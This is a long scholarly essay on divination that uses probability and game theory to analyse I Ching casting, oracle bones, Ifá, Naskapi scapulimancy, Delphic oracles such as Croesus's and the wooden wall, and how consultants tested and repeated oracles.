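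Changing the two moving lines to their opposites gives Heaven below and Water above, which is hexagram 5, *Xu*, or "Waiting". Its general text includes the advice that it is favourable to cross the great river. Her cast has led her to a few sentences in a book with 64 general texts and 384 line texts. None of those sentences mentions a job, so she has to decide how they relate to her employer.

*Extremal diagonal-coherent binary codes* (2026), a mathematical paper, notes that the change from one hexagram to the other is a simple operation in binary arithmetic. If 1 stands for an unbroken line and 0 for a broken one, the first hexagram, read from the bottom, is 111100. If 1 instead stands for a line that moves and 0 for one that doesn't, the moving lines are 000110. Adding the two strings digit by digit, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives 111010, the second hexagram. Any hexagram can turn into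 any other or stay as it is, so there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs.

If the woman asked the same question again, she would have only a one in 64 chance of getting hexagram 34 first. Two Greek seers who looked at the same liver were supposed to agree, but two people who cast for the same question will almost always start from different hexagrams. A believer can reply that each cast belongs to its own moment, which makes the result very hard to check by repetition.

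### How old the procedure is

The core of the I Ching dates from about the ninth century BCE, but the standard description of the stalk procedure is from 1186 CE. It appears in the third chapter of *Introduction to the Study of the Changes*, a short manual for beginners by Zhu Xi, who was probably the most influential Chinese thinker after Confucius. Joseph Adler, who translated the manual, explains that Zhu reconstructed the procedure from a fragment in the Appended Remarks, one of ten appendices to the I Ching. Scholars date these appendices to roughly the fourth to first centuries BCE.

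Zhu revived the technique for a philosophical reason. In a letter of 1175, which Smith, Bol and colleagues (1990) quote in *Chu Hsi and Divination*, he argued that the sages made the I Ching so that people could use divination to decide how to act, and so learn to be good. He thought scholars had lost sight of this for centuries, some treating the book as a source of moral principles and others as a system of number symbolism. His interpretations of the Confucian classics were official doctrine for the civil service examinations from 1313 to 1905, which probably helped make his version of the procedure standard.

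The fragment supports the outline. It gives the number fifty, of which the diviner uses 49, and describes dividing the stalks in two, setting one apart, counting by fours and completing a hexagram in eighteen operations. But it is terse, and small changes in the reconstruction greatly alter the odds. If the diviner set the single stalk apart only in the first of the three divisions, every division would make the smaller removal three times in four. The chances of 6, 7, 8 and 9 would then be 1/64, 9/64, 27/64 and 27/64. A line would move 44 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent, and only about 3 per cent of casts would have no moving line.

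Earlier records don't settle the matter. The *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle compiled around the fourth century BCE, records a number of I Ching readings but doesn't describe how the stalks were handled. *Concerning Chu Hsi's Rules of Interpretation*, an essay on Zhu's rules for reading a cast by its number of moving lines, infers from his examples that those rules were already in common use, and notes that he called his book a collection of "old sayings". The examples may be good evidence, but the phrase is weaker evidence, because Adler takes it to mean the passages that Zhu quotes from the I Ching itself. People in Zhu's day were probably using something like his procedure, and the general technique of counting stalks by fours is over two thousand years old. But the exact probabilities belong to Zhu's version, so applying them to a nobleman of 800 BCE is a guess.

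### Cracked bones and palm nuts

The Shang kings, who ruled in north China before the I Ching existed, got their answers from cracks in heated bone and shell. Their diviners carved hollows in the back of an ox's shoulder blade or a turtle's under-shell to thin it, then heated the hollows until cracks appeared on the other side. Engravers often carved the matter being divined near the cracks.

Historians call these inscriptions charges, and many come in pairs, one positive and one negative. One charge might be that the king's people will receive a harvest this year, and its partner that they may not. On turtle shells the two usually stand on opposite sides of the central line, each with its own cracks, so the diviners divined about each possibility separately. Some translators give the charges as questions, while others take them as statements that the diviners offered for approval, or even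 as attempts to bring about the result the king wanted.

A pair of charges sets out two alternatives, but someone still has to decide which cracks are good. Counting stalks produces a 6, 7, 8 or 9, and two honest people can't disagree about which, whereas a crack can have any angle or length. The inscriptions often record that the king himself read the cracks and announced the outcome, but nobody has recovered a full set of rules for how he did it.

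Ifá, the divination system of the Yoruba of West Africa, is much closer to the I Ching. The diviner holds sixteen palm nuts and tries to grab them all with one hand. He makes a single mark if two nuts stay behind and a double mark if one does. If none or more than two stay behind, he tries again. Eight marks, in two columns of four, complete the figure. Each mark is single or double, so there are 2⁸ = 256 figures. A faster method uses a chain of eight half seed-pods, which can each land either side up, so one throw gives the whole figure. If the pods fell evenly, each figure would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming up. Real pods may well favour one side, and with palm nuts the odds depend on the diviner's grip.

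The largest difference from the I Ching is that an Ifá diviner works from memory instead of a book, having spent years memorising verses for each of the 256 figures. He recites verses that belong to the figure he has cast, and the client listens for one that fits the problem. A client who doubts the reading can't check it against a written text, as someone using the I Ching can, and so depends on the diviner's memory, although another trained diviner could recognise a mistake.

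Other African systems use the same arithmetic on a smaller scale. Kalanga diviners in Botswana throw four pieces of ivory, each with one marked and one unmarked face, so a throw has 2⁴ = 16 possible results. Van Binsbergen (2008), in *African divination across time and space*, treats such four-tablet sets as a major branch of a widespread family of divination systems. According to the anthropologist Richard Werbner, whose work Espírito Santo summarises, most Kalanga know the plain meaning of the sixteen results, but the diviner also has a store of metaphors and riddles for each and chooses among them using what he knows of the client. Werbner thinks this control over meaning keeps divination from being a gamble.

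### Moore's proposal about the Naskapi

Omar Khayyam Moore argued in a 1957 *American Anthropologist* article that divination could help people because its results were random.

The Naskapi, caribou hunters of Labrador and northern Quebec, heated an animal's shoulder blade over hot coals until it cracked and scorched, then read the marks as a map of where to hunt. The choice of direction mattered because a failed hunt could mean hunger or death. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich writes, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019), that they held the bone in an orientation fixed beforehand.

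Moore's argument, which the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit quotes at length in *Randomized Algorithms in "Primitive" Cultures*, has three steps. First, animals hunted too often in one place become wary and evasive, so hunters may do better if they avoid a fixed pattern. Second, people find it very difficult to behave without a pattern, even when they try. Third, cracks in a bone almost certainly have no connection with the results of past hunts, so following them would break up the hunters' habits. Moore did not claim that the Naskapi intended this, since they thought they were finding out where the caribou were.

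Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, shows when this would work. In a simple example, hunters and caribou can each go to an eastern or a western valley. The hunt succeeds 60 per cent of the time if both go east, where there is good cover, 30 per cent of the time if both go west, and never if they go to different valleys.

Hunters who always go east because the hunting is better there will teach the caribou to stay away, and their success rate will fall towards zero. If they instead choose at random, going east one time in three and west the rest, they succeed 1/3 × 60 = 20 per cent of the time when the caribou are in the east and 2/3 × 30 = 20 per cent of the time when the caribou are in the west. They can count on 20 per cent wherever the caribou go, and no other split between east and west guarantees them as much.

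The example also shows that Moore's argument depends on two conditions. One is that the bone gives roughly the right odds. A bone that pointed each way half the time would guarantee only 15 per cent, because the caribou could settle in the west. That is still better than a habit the caribou have learned, so this condition is not very demanding.

The other condition, which matters much more, is that the caribou must respond to the hunters. If they ignore the hunters and spend 70 per cent of their time in the east because the grazing is better, hunters who always go east succeed 0.7 × 60 = 42 per cent of the time. Those who follow the bone keep to the random mixture and succeed only 20 per cent of the time, so they get less than half as much food.

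Moore's article became well known, and textbooks repeated its argument. Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983) attacked it most directly, in *Divination: "Adaptive" From Whose Perspective?*. They deny that the hunters randomised at all, and that caribou numbers depend on how much people hunt. If they are right about the caribou, part of the case for spreading the hunt around disappears. But their claim about numbers does not quite answer Moore, because a herd could learn to avoid a valley without changing size.

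Espírito Santo gives a slightly different version of the benefit Moore describes, in which repeated success in one area depletes the game there. This is plausible for animals that stay put, but it is a poor argument for randomness. Hunters who want to rest an area can rotate between valleys, and being unpredictable only helps if the animals can learn the rotation.

Vollweiler and Sanchez also argue that people steered the result, and I don't think Moore should get the benefit of the doubt on this point.

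Frank Speck, whose 1935 ethnography was the main source on the practice, wrote that practitioners used "cunning and ingeniousness" to interpret the burnt marks. They imagined the marks as rivers, lakes, trails, camps and animals. Even if the cracks are independent of past hunts, the man who reads them is influenced by those hunts. If he expects caribou at a certain lake, he can find that lake on the bone and fall back into his old hunting habits. Stalks or coins would have suited Moore's theory much better, because they leave so little room for reading expectations into the result.

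The Naskapi's neighbours also used such oracles for purposes that Moore's theory does not cover. The Reciprocal Research Network's *shoulder blade*, an online museum record, quotes James VanStone on the Montagnais of Lake St. John, who consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as about where and when to hunt. Being unpredictable could help hunters, because animals can learn to avoid them, but it does not help anyone forecast the weather. Moore therefore identified at most a side benefit of using the bones to plan hunts.

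His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is only plausible, since it isn't based on a count of hunts. Testing it would take a long record of what the bone indicated, where the hunters went and what they killed, and a similar record of hunts they planned by their own judgement.

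## How ambiguous answers were interpreted

Croesus, who ruled Lydia in what is now western Turkey, asked Delphi in about 547 BCE whether he should go to war with Persia. He had tested several oracles and trusted only Delphi and one other. According to Herodotus, both replied that if he attacked the Persians he would destroy a great empire. They also advised him to find the most powerful Greeks and ally with them. Croesus was so pleased that he gave every man at Delphi two gold coins. He formed an alliance with Sparta and marched east, but Cyrus of Persia defeated and captured him, and Croesus's own empire fell.

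In Herodotus's sequel to the story, Croesus sent his chains to Delphi and asked whether the god was ashamed of having encouraged him. The Pythia answered that even a god cannot escape fate, and that Croesus had only himself to blame because he should have sent again to ask whether Apollo meant Cyrus's empire or his own. Croesus accepted this. The historian Peter Green, in a 1979 review for The New York Review of Books, reads the passage as Delphi's attempt to explain away a real and embarrassing error. He thinks the oracle did encourage Croesus, since the king undoubtedly made rich offerings to Delphi and they need some explanation.

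### What the answer told Croesus

Suppose that before consulting the oracle, Croesus gave himself a 60 per cent chance of victory, or odds of 60 to 40. To revise those odds after hearing the answer, he should multiply them by the chance that the oracle would give that answer if he was going to win, divided by the chance that it would give the same answer if he was going to lose.

Suppose Croesus thought he had a 60 per cent chance of victory. An oracle that picks the right side nine times in ten would be nine times as likely to tell him "You will win" if he was going to win as if he was going to lose. Hearing that answer would have raised his odds from 60 to 40 to 540 to 40, a 93 per cent chance. Croesus treated Apollo's promise that a great empire would fall as if it were that answer, but Apollo could truthfully make the promise whoever won. If he was equally likely to make it in either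 case, Croesus should have kept his estimate at 60 per cent.

The answer did contain some information, because it ruled out a stalemate. Suppose Croesus had initially put the chance of victory at 45 per cent, defeat at 30 per cent and the survival of both empires at 25 per cent. If he believed the oracle, he should have dropped the last possibility and raised his estimates to 60 per cent for victory and 40 per cent for defeat. Victory would still have been one and a half times as likely as defeat, so he would have learned nothing about who would win.

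A suspicious king could also have taken vagueness itself as a bad sign, depending on how the oracle chose its words. Suppose Apollo answered plainly half the time when he foresaw a victory, but was vague the other half and whenever he foresaw a defeat. A vague answer would then be half as likely before a victory as before a defeat, and hearing one would lower a 60 per cent chance of victory to 43 per cent.

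In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle used the oracle as an example of a style to avoid. Diviners speak in general terms, he explains, because they make fewer mistakes that way. A player who has to guess how many objects someone is holding is more likely to be right if he says "odd" or "even" than if he names a number.

### Where the riddles come from

In the second book of *On Divination*, Cicero answers his brother and also points out that the prophecy would have come true either way. He then asks why anyone should believe that Croesus ever received it, since Herodotus could have made it up.

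Joseph Fontenrose asked that question about the whole Delphic record in *The Delphic Oracle* (1978). His catalogue contains 535 responses, according to the classicist Julia Kindt in *Revisiting Delphi*. He called a response "Historical" if the first author to report it was alive when the Pythia gave it, and "Quasi-Historical" if it belongs to historical times but the first person to record it lived later. "Legendary" responses belong to the age of myth, like the one Agamemnon received about the Trojan War. Poets and other writers invented the "Fictional" ones for their own works. Fontenrose numbered 75 responses as Historical and 268 as Quasi-Historical, which leaves 192 in the other two classes, most of them Legendary.

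The Historical responses are mostly dull. Lisa Raphals, who has put much of the catalogue into a searchable table, labels 48 of the 75 as about cult, which includes sacrifices, festivals and temples. Cities asked whether to honour a god in some new way, and Apollo generally approved. Fontenrose concluded that from 450 BCE at the latest, Delphi gave little except approvals, instructions about worship and "safe statements which anybody could make". Kindt explains that Fontenrose found the famous ambiguous predictions mostly in works about events long before their authors' lifetimes.

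In 431 BCE, Sparta received one of the boldest Historical responses when it asked about going to war with Athens. Thucydides reports as hearsay that Apollo promised victory if the Spartans fought with all their strength, and promised his help whether they called on him or not. The response clearly favored Sparta, although its condition would have excused a defeat.

Green admired the catalogue but thought Fontenrose went much too far in rejecting almost every response from before 450 BCE. Very little writing survives from the three centuries before that date, so hardly any of their responses could qualify as Historical, whatever the Pythia had really told people. Green considered it circular to judge these earlier responses by the standard of the later, plainer ones. He also found it hard to believe that Greek cities had sent lavish gifts for three hundred years in return for routine approvals.

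Fontenrose replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that "Historical" was only his label for early reporting and did not mean "authentic". He also accused Green of circular reasoning. Green had inferred from Herodotus that Delphi lost confidence in prediction after its mistakes about Persia, and then used that loss to explain why only Herodotus's oracles look so different. Fontenrose thought anyone who trusted these oracles needed evidence outside Herodotus, because no verifiable response from any oracle resembled them.

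Early writing is scarce, but both contemporary and later reports survive of oracles from the fourth century BCE. The responses that contemporaries recorded are plain, while later writers tell of riddles. Pausanias, writing about five hundred years later, has Delphi warn the Theban general Epaminondas to beware of *pelagos*, the Greek for "sea". Epaminondas avoided ships and died near a wood called Pelagos. Diodorus, writing some three centuries after the event, has the Pythia tell Philip of Macedon that the bull is garlanded and the sacrificer is ready. Philip took the bull to be the king of Persia, but an assassin killed Philip himself. The absence of such riddles from contemporary records is good evidence that storytellers produced most of them.

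This evidence falls short of proof, because the contemporary record is also a selection. Many Historical responses survive as inscriptions, and a city that wanted a new festival had more reason to carve Apollo's approval in stone than a frightening warning about a war. Fontenrose replied to Green that early reporting doesn't make a response authentic. By the same reasoning, he can't reject a response as false just because it was reported late.

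Compton mentions that Robert Parker and John Hart accept some of the riddles that Fontenrose rejects. Kindt (2008), in *Oracular Ambiguity as a Mediation Triple*, reports that Lisa Maurizio counts every surviving oracle as genuine in the sense that Greeks accepted it as part of the Delphic tradition. Her definition makes the stories valuable evidence for what Greeks believed about oracles, but it doesn't help establish what a consultant at Delphi was likely to hear.

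### The wooden wall

The hardest case for Fontenrose is the pair of answers Athens received as the Persian king Xerxes prepared to invade Greece in 480 BCE. He marked both as doubtful rather than false. He conceded, as Green points out, that nobody could easily have passed off invented oracles this public on Athenians old enough to remember the crisis.

In Herodotus's account, as soon as the Athenian envoys sit down, the Pythia, Aristonice, tells them to flee to the ends of the earth and says that fire and war will destroy their city and many others. The envoys despair, and Timon, a leading Delphian, advises them to go back in carrying branches, the sign of people begging for protection. They ask the god for a better answer and say they will stay in the shrine until they die if they don't get one.

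The Pythia then tells them that Athena cannot win over her father Zeus, and that the enemy will take everything in Attica, the territory of Athens. But Zeus will grant Athena a "wooden wall", which alone will survive and will help the Athenians and their children. She tells them to withdraw rather than wait for the approaching army, which they will face another day. She ends by addressing "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, saying it will destroy women's children at sowing time or at harvest.

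The envoys thought this was milder, wrote it down and took it home. The assembly heard many interpretations, of which two conflicted most sharply. Some of the older men thought the wooden wall was the Acropolis, the citadel of Athens, because a thorn hedge had once surrounded it. Others took it to mean the fleet and wanted to prepare the ships, but they had trouble with the lines about Salamis. The professional interpreters of oracles thought these lines foretold that Athens would lose a sea battle there. They advised the Athenians to offer no resistance and settle in another country.

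Themistocles, who had recently become one of the city's leading politicians, argued that the god would have called Salamis "cruel" instead of "divine" if Athenians were going to die there. The "women's children" who would die must therefore be the enemy's. The Athenians preferred this reading to that of the professional interpreters, and decided to meet the Persians at sea. A few people who still thought the oracle meant the Acropolis barricaded it with doors and planks, and the Persians killed them there. The Greek fleet then won the battle of Salamis.

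Like the "great empire" answer, the line about Salamis foretells a disaster without naming the losers. Themistocles argued that a god who foresaw Athenian deaths there would be less likely to call the island "divine". The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because "divine" was a conventional compliment in Greek verse. He also had a better reason to favor a sea battle. A few years earlier he had persuaded the Athenians to spend their new silver on warships, so by 480 they were best equipped to fight at sea.

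Nobody in the debate suggested ignoring Apollo, but his answer didn't settle what to do. The episode is therefore ideal evidence for the view that Greek cities continued their arguments by debating what the god meant. Bowden rejects this view, and he distrusts Herodotus's accounts of both the consultations and the debates that followed. The mention of Salamis also looks as if someone wrote or improved it after the battle. An Athenian debate about an alarming oracle is believable, and Green argues that the gist matters more than the exact verses. But Themistocles' argument depends on one exact word, so anyone who accepts only the gist can't treat that argument as historical.

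Croesus consulted Delphi again before his war, but he asked how long his reign would last, not whose empire would fall. Herodotus's Athenians, by contrast, went back about the answer that troubled them and received a more useful one, but only after begging.

### Socrates and a plain answer

Even a clear answer could need interpretation. In Plato's *Apology*, a version of the speech Socrates made at his trial in 399 BCE, Socrates says that his friend Chaerephon went to Delphi and asked whether anyone was wiser than Socrates. The Pythia replied that no one was.

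Socrates was baffled, because he did not think he was wise at all. But he was sure that the god would not lie, since that would not be right for a god. After a long time he went to question a politician with a reputation for wisdom, so that he could go back to the oracle and point to a man wiser than himself. He found that the politician thought he knew important things but did not. Socrates didn't know them either, but he was wiser to the small extent that he didn't think he did.

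Socrates then questioned the poets, who could not explain their own poems. He compared them to seers and givers of oracles, who also say many fine things without understanding them. The craftsmen knew their crafts, but thought this made them wise about everything else. Socrates concluded that the god was using him as an example, and meant that the wisest people are those who recognise, as he did, that their wisdom is worth very little.

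The oracle told Chaerephon that no one was wiser than Socrates. The sentence is clear, though it would also be true if everyone were equally foolish. Chaerephon presumably took it as a compliment, but Socrates treated it as a riddle because the obvious reading conflicted with what he knew about himself. He was willing to test what the god meant, but never whether the god was truthful. If the politician he questioned had been wise, Socrates might have looked for another interpretation rather than conclude that Apollo was wrong.

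The story also shows the limits of Fontenrose's labels. He lists this response as Historical, and Raphals dates it, with a question mark, to before 430 BCE. But the earliest evidence comes from followers defending Socrates' memory, and they disagree on the wording. In Xenophon's *Apology*, the god says that no one is more free, more just or more self-controlled.

### Mu Jiang and Nan Kuai

The early Chinese chronicle *Zuozhuan* has two stories in which someone refuses to take a favourable I Ching result at face value. In both, good fortune depends on the character of the person asking.

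Mu Jiang was the widow of one duke of Lu, a state in eastern China, and the mother of the next. She joined her lover in a plot against the state's leading families, and when it failed, the authorities confined her to the Eastern Palace. When she arrived, she had a diviner consult the yarrow stalks about her future. Five of the six lines changed, turning hexagram 52, *Gen* or "Mountain", into hexagram 17, *Sui* or "Following". The diviner told her that "Following" implied going out, so she would soon leave.

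Mu Jiang disagreed. The text for "Following" has four words of good omen, *yuan*, *heng*, *li* and *zhen*, and then "no blame". She interpreted the four words as virtues, roughly goodness, harmony, right conduct and steadfastness, and said that someone who had them could be "following" without blame. She said she lacked all four, because she had taken part in a rebellion, brought no peace to the state, harmed herself and forgotten her position for the sake of an affair. She said she would never get out, and she died in the palace in 564 BCE.

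In 530 BCE, Nan Kuai governed the town of Bi for the Ji family, the most powerful in Lu, and was planning to rebel against them. He consulted the stalks, apparently without naming his plan, and got hexagram 2 with the fifth line moving, which reads "A yellow skirt: greatest good fortune." He was very pleased and showed it to the nobleman Zifu Huibo, saying only that he had an undertaking in mind.

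Huibo replied that the line held good for a loyal and trustworthy undertaking, and that any other would fail. He based this on the wording. Yellow stood for loyalty at heart because it was the colour of the centre, and a skirt stood for the respect owed by a subordinate because it was worn on the lower body. He added that nobody should use the I Ching to ask about dangerous schemes, and asked what Nan Kuai was planning. Nan Kuai went ahead with the revolt, which collapsed within two years, and he fled to a neighbouring state.

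Both readers treated the lucky text as conditional. If "greatest good fortune" applies only to loyal plans, a disloyal man can take no encouragement from it, even when the stalks clearly produce it. He first has to judge his own plan, and he does not need the stalks for that. Mu Jiang's reading is especially striking because it went against her interests. Croesus chose the interpretation he wanted, but when an expert offered Mu Jiang the one she wanted, she argued him out of it.

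The same rule makes the I Ching very hard to refute. If a favourable line comes before a disaster, a believer can always find a virtue the unlucky person lacked. The chronicler knew how both stories ended, just as Herodotus knew who won at Salamis, and he may well have composed the speeches himself. The stories are better evidence for how educated people thought one should read the I Ching than for what a prisoner said in the sixth century BCE.

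### Rules and intuitions

In *Reduction, generation, and truth*, the anthropologist William Matthews distinguishes two ways of getting from a result to a specific verdict. In "generative" interpretation, which he illustrates with Cuban Ifá, diviners make as much room as possible for intuitive associations so that they can connect the result with the client's life. In "reductive" interpretation, which he illustrates with a Chinese method called six lines prediction, fixed and highly formal rules leave as little room as possible for such associations.

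Six lines prediction uses hexagrams but largely ignores the poetic texts of the I Ching. In the usual version, the diviner assigns each line a category, such as wealth, parents or children, and one of five phases: wood, fire, earth, metal or water. If a client asks about money, the diviner looks at the wealth line. If that line belongs to wood, a reading on a water day strengthens it because water nourishes wood, and a reading on a metal day weakens it because metal cuts wood. Other rules cover moving lines and the month. The rules are complicated, but a diviner who reports that the money will not come can give a reason for each step. Six lines prediction belongs to a family of methods that Matthews, in *Cosmic Coherence*, calls "Eight Trigrams prediction".

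Some anthropologists who studied generative methods have argued that a diviner's verdict can neither match nor fail to match the facts. Matthews thinks these anthropologists have overlooked reductive methods and should take diviners seriously when diviners claim to describe the world. An interpreter who follows published rules is more accountable, because a colleague can point out his mistakes and he may have to commit himself to a verdict he didn't expect. But strict rules don't make a method accurate. Even if the diviner follows every rule correctly, the phase of the day has no effect on anyone's money.

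In *Divination and Human Nature* (2016), Peter Struck studies how Plato, Aristotle, the Stoics and later philosophers tried to explain why divination sometimes seemed to work. He thinks they were describing what people now call intuition, which is knowing something without being aware of how you came to know it. Aristotle, for example, thought a dream could give early warning of an illness, because a sleeper might notice a slight disturbance in the body that they would miss while awake and busy.

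In a consultation, this means a riddle or a cast helps people voice something they have already half grasped. Mu Jiang is a good example, since she knew what she had done and the text gave her four headings under which to say it. Themistocles may be another, if his reading of one adjective expressed his confidence in the fleet. Struck's account suits generative interpretation much better than six lines prediction, whose rules are meant to keep intuition out. It also rests mainly on philosophers' theories, which give a good idea of what educated Greeks thought was happening but can't establish that the intuitions people brought to oracles were sound. Croesus, for example, wrongly expected to win.

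An experiment could measure how much intuition contributes to each method by giving several diviners the same cast and question but telling each a different story about the client. If Matthews is right, the readings should vary a lot with Ifá and much less with six lines prediction.

### Protection or an invitation to judge

In a second-century CE satire by Lucian, a minor god complains that Apollo's oracles are so obscure that listeners need another Apollo to interpret them. Lucian's point is that Apollo is hiding his ignorance. Many modern scholars have agreed that Delphi used obscure language to avoid being wrong. Parke and Wormell, for example, thought that metaphors were convenient for the Pythia because people could find a suitable interpretation after the event.

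Kindt disagrees, arguing that oracles in the stories often come true in ways too far-fetched for anyone at Delphi to have planned. Cleomenes of Sparta, for example, heard that he would capture Argos. He set fire to a grove with enemy soldiers inside, then learned that it belonged to a hero called Argos and realised that the prophecy had already come true. Kindt also points out that only a few precise events would satisfy such an oracle. She thinks the stories encourage people to question their assumptions, because the characters who succeed consider that a word might mean something else, while those who see only what they want to see fail.

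Her objection counts against the idea that a cunning priesthood had a formula for every occasion. It is weaker against the idea that obscurity protected the oracle, because obscurity could do that without anyone planning it. Nobody at Delphi needed to know about the grove, because believers looked for a fulfilment after the campaign had failed, among all the people, places and objects that might share a name with a city. There may be a great many possible fulfilments, even though each one is precise.

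If Fontenrose and Bowden are right about ordinary consultations, though, Delphi seldom needed this protection. Suppose Apollo tells a city that it will be better to found a festival, and the next harvest fails. Nobody can find out whether the harvest would have been worse without the festival. A plain approval is as safe from disproof as a riddle, and more useful because the city knows what to do.

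The argument that ambiguity returns judgement to the consultant depends on whether he notices that he is supplying the answer himself. If he knows that he is reading his own opinion into a vague answer, he has gained a chance to think and lost nothing. If he believes that the opinion came from the god, he will count it twice, first as his own view and then as Apollo's confirmation. In the earlier example, Croesus should have remained 60 per cent confident, but he acted as if he were almost certain.

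Open disagreement gives some protection against this mistake. The Athenians heard at least two rival readings of the wooden wall from people who had to give their reasons, so they could see that they were choosing between human arguments. Croesus heard no rival reading. In Herodotus, one adviser, a Lydian named Sandanis, opposed the war, but he argued that the Persians were too poor to be worth conquering and never asked which empire the god had meant.

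## How consultants tested oracles, and why failures did not end belief

Croesus misread the answer that led him to war, but he had tested the oracles before choosing which to consult. According to Herodotus, he sent messengers to seven oracles, six Greek and one in Libya. Each messenger was to count the days from leaving the Lydian capital and, on the hundredth, ask what Croesus was doing. On that day Croesus cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid, which he thought nobody could guess. The Pythia's reply mentioned the smell of a tortoise cooking with lamb, with bronze beneath and bronze on top. Croesus was also satisfied with the answer from the shrine of the hero Amphiaraus. Herodotus doesn't know what that answer was and knows of no record of the other five.

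This was a well-designed test. Croesus knew the answer, which was too strange to guess, and the oracles had no ordinary way of finding it out. All seven had to answer on the same day, so none could copy another. But the test was a single question about the present, and Croesus was going to ask about the future.

Herodotus wrote more than a century later, and the story suits Delphi so well that it is probably a legend. It is still good evidence that Greeks could imagine testing an oracle. Some thought that doing so was rude. In Xenophon's *Education of Cyrus*, a largely fictional life of the Persian king, Croesus admits that he offended Apollo by testing whether the god could tell the truth, and remarks that even decent men don't like people who distrust them.

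### Whether people wanted accurate answers

Someone who boils a tortoise to test an oracle presumably wants correct information from it, but many anthropologists deny that this is what divination is usually for. Martin Holbraad, who studied Ifá in Cuba, argues that if divination is a technique for learning about the world then "it is an astonishingly bad one", so it must be a mistake to think diviners are trying to supply accurate information. Hong, who quotes him, also reports Holbraad's alternative view that a diviner's verdict changes the world instead of describing it. This makes sense for a client who is told that a god has chosen him for the priesthood, because the verdict gives him a new duty and there may be no independent fact to check it against.

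Other scholars have proposed that divination calms anxiety, settles quarrels or helps rulers stay in power. Pascal Boyer, a cognitive anthropologist, complained that they had explained it as "everything one could think of, except as an attempt to acquire accurate information".

Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, defend that neglected explanation. They describe divination as an "epistemic technology", a tool for finding out hidden facts in order to act on them. Hong answers Holbraad by saying that people everywhere sometimes keep using methods that work badly. This seems right. Doctors bled their patients for centuries and usually harmed them, but we still accept that they were trying to cure people.

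Hong and Henrich also argue that divination's other functions depend on belief in its accuracy. A general can use a sheep's liver to encourage his troops only if they think livers reveal something. The argument works for morale but less well for settling disputes, since two football captains can accept a coin toss without believing that it reveals who ought to kick off.

The way clients treat diviners is better evidence. Diviners with better reputations attract more clients and can charge more. Consultations can also be expensive, because diviners often charge substantial fees and many rituals require an animal to sacrifice, but the expense alone proves little, since people also pay for weddings. Hong and Henrich interviewed 76 villagers from the Yi and the Wa, two ethnic groups in south-west China, and 96 per cent of them thought that some diviners were better than others. All 16 people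 in a smaller group compared consulting several diviners to seeing several doctors.

Clients also tested diviners by hiding their own suspicions. Hong retells a case from Suzette Heald's fieldwork in Uganda, in which a schoolboy called Charles went to a diviner about an illness. The diviner suggested ancestral powers, then ghosts, then witchcraft by a woman Charles would call "mother", and listed common women's names. Charles said no to everything. He later admitted that he did suspect witchcraft and that one of the names was a real possibility, but he wanted the diviner to tell him. His test was strict, but it could only show whether the diviner shared his suspicion, and they might both have been wrong.

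The Mambila of Cameroon test the spiders they use for divination much as Croesus tested oracles. A diviner asks a spider "Am I here?", or whether he will eat porridge that day, and discards it if it answers wrongly. But a spider that answers at random will pass half the time, and it will do no better on the next question than one that failed.

It is hard to see why people would do any of this if they didn't care about being told the truth. Holbraad may still be right about verdicts that give a client a new role or obligation, but a man who asks where his lost cattle are wants to find them.

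### Asking again, and asking someone else

Hong and Henrich emphasize that diviners repeat their procedures. A Nupe diviner in Nigeria said he cast his shells several times because nobody believes important news on hearing it once. The Tiv, also in Nigeria, were satisfied only when at least four signs agreed. The Quiché Maya established the cause of an illness by getting the same result from a procedure four times. The Santal of South Asia planted twigs to locate a witch, and if the results conflicted, they suspected the witch of interfering.

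Some of this repetition has other explanations. S. F. Nadel, who recorded the Nupe diviner's remark, thought the diviner might just be waiting for a pattern he found easier to read. Among the Yi, one diviner drops an egg yolk into water and reads the bubbles to decide which animal a sick person should sacrifice. A doubtful client can have a second diviner check the choice by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. If the cracks are bad, the client starts again and continues until they are good.

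Greek armies also kept sacrificing after a bad omen. Raphals, whom Hong quotes, reasonably points out that a general who only wanted to raise morale had no reason to repeat a sacrifice once he had the answer he wanted, yet Greek generals did. But people who try again mainly after a "no" will get a "yes" far more often than they should, however sincere they are. Xenophon's hungry army is stronger evidence of sincerity, because it stayed put while the answer was no.

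Worshippers in Taiwan use a stricter rule. They drop two crescent-shaped blocks, each with a flat and a rounded side, and if one lands flat side up and the other rounded side up, they take it as a yes from the god. Hong reports that a confirmed answer typically takes three yeses in a row. If each throw has an even chance of a yes, the chance of three in a row is one in eight.

Demanding three yeses would make sense if the throws were informative but unreliable. If each throw gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time, a worshipper who began undecided could be 77 per cent sure after three yeses, because 0.6³ (0.216) is more than three times 0.4³ (0.064). If each throw is right only half the time, three yeses, or even thirty, leave him at 50 per cent. In that case the rule makes approval rarer but no more likely to be right. Even then, someone who brings a new plan after each refusal has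 about an even chance of getting one of his first five plans approved.

A second source can be more useful than a second throw, but only if it answers independently. In about 388 BCE the Spartan king Agesipolis wanted to invade Argos, whose people would announce a sacred truce whenever a Spartan army approached. Xenophon relates that Agesipolis went to Olympia and asked Zeus whether he could rightly refuse a truce that the Argives had claimed dishonestly. Zeus said he could. Agesipolis then went to Delphi and asked Apollo whether he agreed with his father, Zeus, about the truce, and Apollo emphatically agreed.

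Aristotle tells a version of this story in his *Rhetoric* and explains that the question was clever because it would be shameful for Apollo to contradict his father. Agesipolis had made sure the second answer would match the first. If he had asked Delphi his original question without mentioning Olympia, the agreement would have been more informative to him, but possibly less useful for silencing objections.

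The Assyrian king Sargon died in battle in 705 BCE and never received a proper burial, which looked like a sign of divine anger. In a damaged text that scholars call *The Sin of Sargon*, his son and successor Sennacherib says he investigated Sargon's offence by dividing his liver-readers into groups that could not talk to each other and putting the question to each group. The groups all agreed. The text may come from the reign of Sennacherib's son and had a political purpose, so it is uncertain whether this happened. But whoever wrote it knew that agreement among experts means little if they can consult each other.

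Separating the groups prevents collusion, but it can't rule out luck or shared mistakes. If each group examined its own sheep and answered yes or no, three groups would agree by luck one time in four, and four groups one time in eight. If they all examined the same liver, they might agree only because they had learned from the same tablets.

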